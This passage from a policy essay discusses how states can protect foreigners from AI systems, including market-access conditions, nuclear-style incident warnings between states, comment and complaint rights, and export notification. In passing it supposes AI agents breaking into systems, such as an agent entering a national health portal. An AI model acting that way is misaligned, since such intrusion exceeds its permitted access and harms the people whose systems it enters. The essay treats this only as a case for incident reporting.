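A state that receives foreign AI systems can regulate the companies behind them by setting conditions for access to its market. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires larger foreign companies to appoint a local representative, which gives officials somebody to question and fine. A market as small as Uruguay, with about 3.5 million people, gives its government little leverage to impose such conditions, but neighbouring Brazil and Argentina have more than 250 million people between them. If all three required developers to report break-ins by their AI agents on the same form and by the same deadline,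 Uruguay would gain bargaining power and developers would have one procedure to follow.

Conditions on market access protect people from companies much better than from governments. Nigeria can fine a firm that sells scoring software in Lagos, but it cannot make a European ministry explain why its software flagged a Nigerian student's visa application. To get that explanation, she has to rely on European law or a treaty.

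### Warnings between states

In September 2026, Axios reported an incident channel and a new dialogue on AI between the United States and China, two months after Brookings described a widening divide between them. The channel is too new to judge. If it stops a panic or an accident from spreading, people everywhere will benefit, but it gives no other government a right to a warning.

Nuclear law offers a wider model. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify other countries that a nuclear accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, Russia and China have all joined. The case for such a duty is in one respect stronger for AI, because Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, while Australia had no comparable way to learn that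 an agent had entered its Medicare portal.

An AI version would need a contact office in each country so that warnings did not end up in a public inbox. The warnings would have to leave out the technical method behind an incident, because the method could leak. The system would work only if states themselves received information about incidents. The frontier reporting laws of California, New York and the EU could provide this information if they let officials pass reports to foreign authorities.

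### Changes a state can make alone

A state can let foreigners comment on a proposed rule without a treaty. American agencies already have to let "interested persons" of any nationality comment on most proposed regulations. Foreign companies have stronger protection. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government that drafts a technical regulation with a significant effect on trade must generally notify other members and take their comments into account. A firm in Lagos can therefore ask Nigeria's government to object to a costly EU standard, but parents in Almaty who want the EU to restrict an export have no equivalent procedure.

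An open web form would reach only some of the people affected. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, against 67 percent worldwide. A ministry that wanted to know how its visa software treats Nigerians would learn more by asking Nigerian universities, lawyers and former applicants directly. Article 16 of the Council of Europe's treaty also supports consulting people abroad. It says members should consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights a system may affect, and it does not limit this to residents.

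Impact assessments could list effects abroad next to the domestic total, as US federal agencies should already do under Circular A-4. Legislators and journalists could then see what the domestic total left out, and officials would not have to decide how much weight a foreigner's loss deserves.

Complaint rights are the most useful change for individuals. If the EU added "wherever they are" to the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, the student in Lagos would no longer depend on a disputed reading of the Act. The right would still be of little use to people who do not know that a system has flagged them, so organisations should be able to complain on behalf of a group. The Council of Europe's report on its treaty mentions this possibility.

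About fifty governments have agreed to keep a contact point that hears complaints that companies have broken the OECD's guidelines on responsible business, including in other countries. Foreigners can use this procedure to get a hearing and sometimes a public finding, but they seldom get a remedy. In 2015 the British contact point, acting on a complaint from human rights groups, criticised the surveillance company Gamma for lacking proper human rights policies and checks. It could not establish that Gamma had supplied the software that the complainants said Bahrain had used against activists, and it had no power to order compensation.

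### Objections

Some governments see international duties of this kind as a loss of sovereignty. The analyst Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. This is a strong argument against expecting Washington to accept outside inspectors or a foreign veto over new models. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to warn or to listen, because the American government would still make every decision about its own developers. The United States accepted a duty to warn for nuclear accidents, and it has now agreed to an incident channel with its main rival.

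Others object that talks are too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The Council of Europe's governments began considering a treaty in May 2019 and adopted the text five years later, but as of December 2026 it has not taken effect. During that time, California and New York both drafted and passed frontier AI laws. But a slow treaty may eventually spread widely. Hoxtell notes that the Council's earlier conventions on cybercrime and data protection spread well beyond Europe. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many domestic gaps before they agree internationally on what to prohibit.

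A more serious objection is that protection can become a pretext for large markets to impose their own rules. Okolo and Raji report criticism that EU-style laws may not suit the norms, economies and enforcement capacity of poorer countries. The laws' definition of harm may not suit them either. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists environmental damage and threats to African values among the main risks, and its concerns include electronic waste, data centres that strain water supplies and the loss of indigenous knowledge. An EU rule that made exporters check their training data for bias would not address most of these. If Europeans wrote the all-affected principle into their own procedures but consulted Africans only about a European list of risks, Africans could influence how those risks were handled but not which risks were on the list.

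The rules on trade in dangerous chemicals suggest a way to protect people abroad without deciding for them. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, a country that exports a chemical it has banned at home must notify the importing country, and members must respect one another's decisions to refuse certain listed chemicals. If a French company planned to export emotion-recognition cameras for schools in Kazakhstan, a similar rule for AI would require France to tell Kazakhstan before export that the EU prohibits emotion recognition in schools, and why. Kazakhstan's government could then refuse the cameras, demand tests or buy them anyway.

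That procedure respects the buyer's sovereignty and would help governments that lack the staff to assess a product themselves. But it would not help the Guinean traveller in Tunisia or the journalists in Azerbaijan, who need protection from the government that receives the notice.
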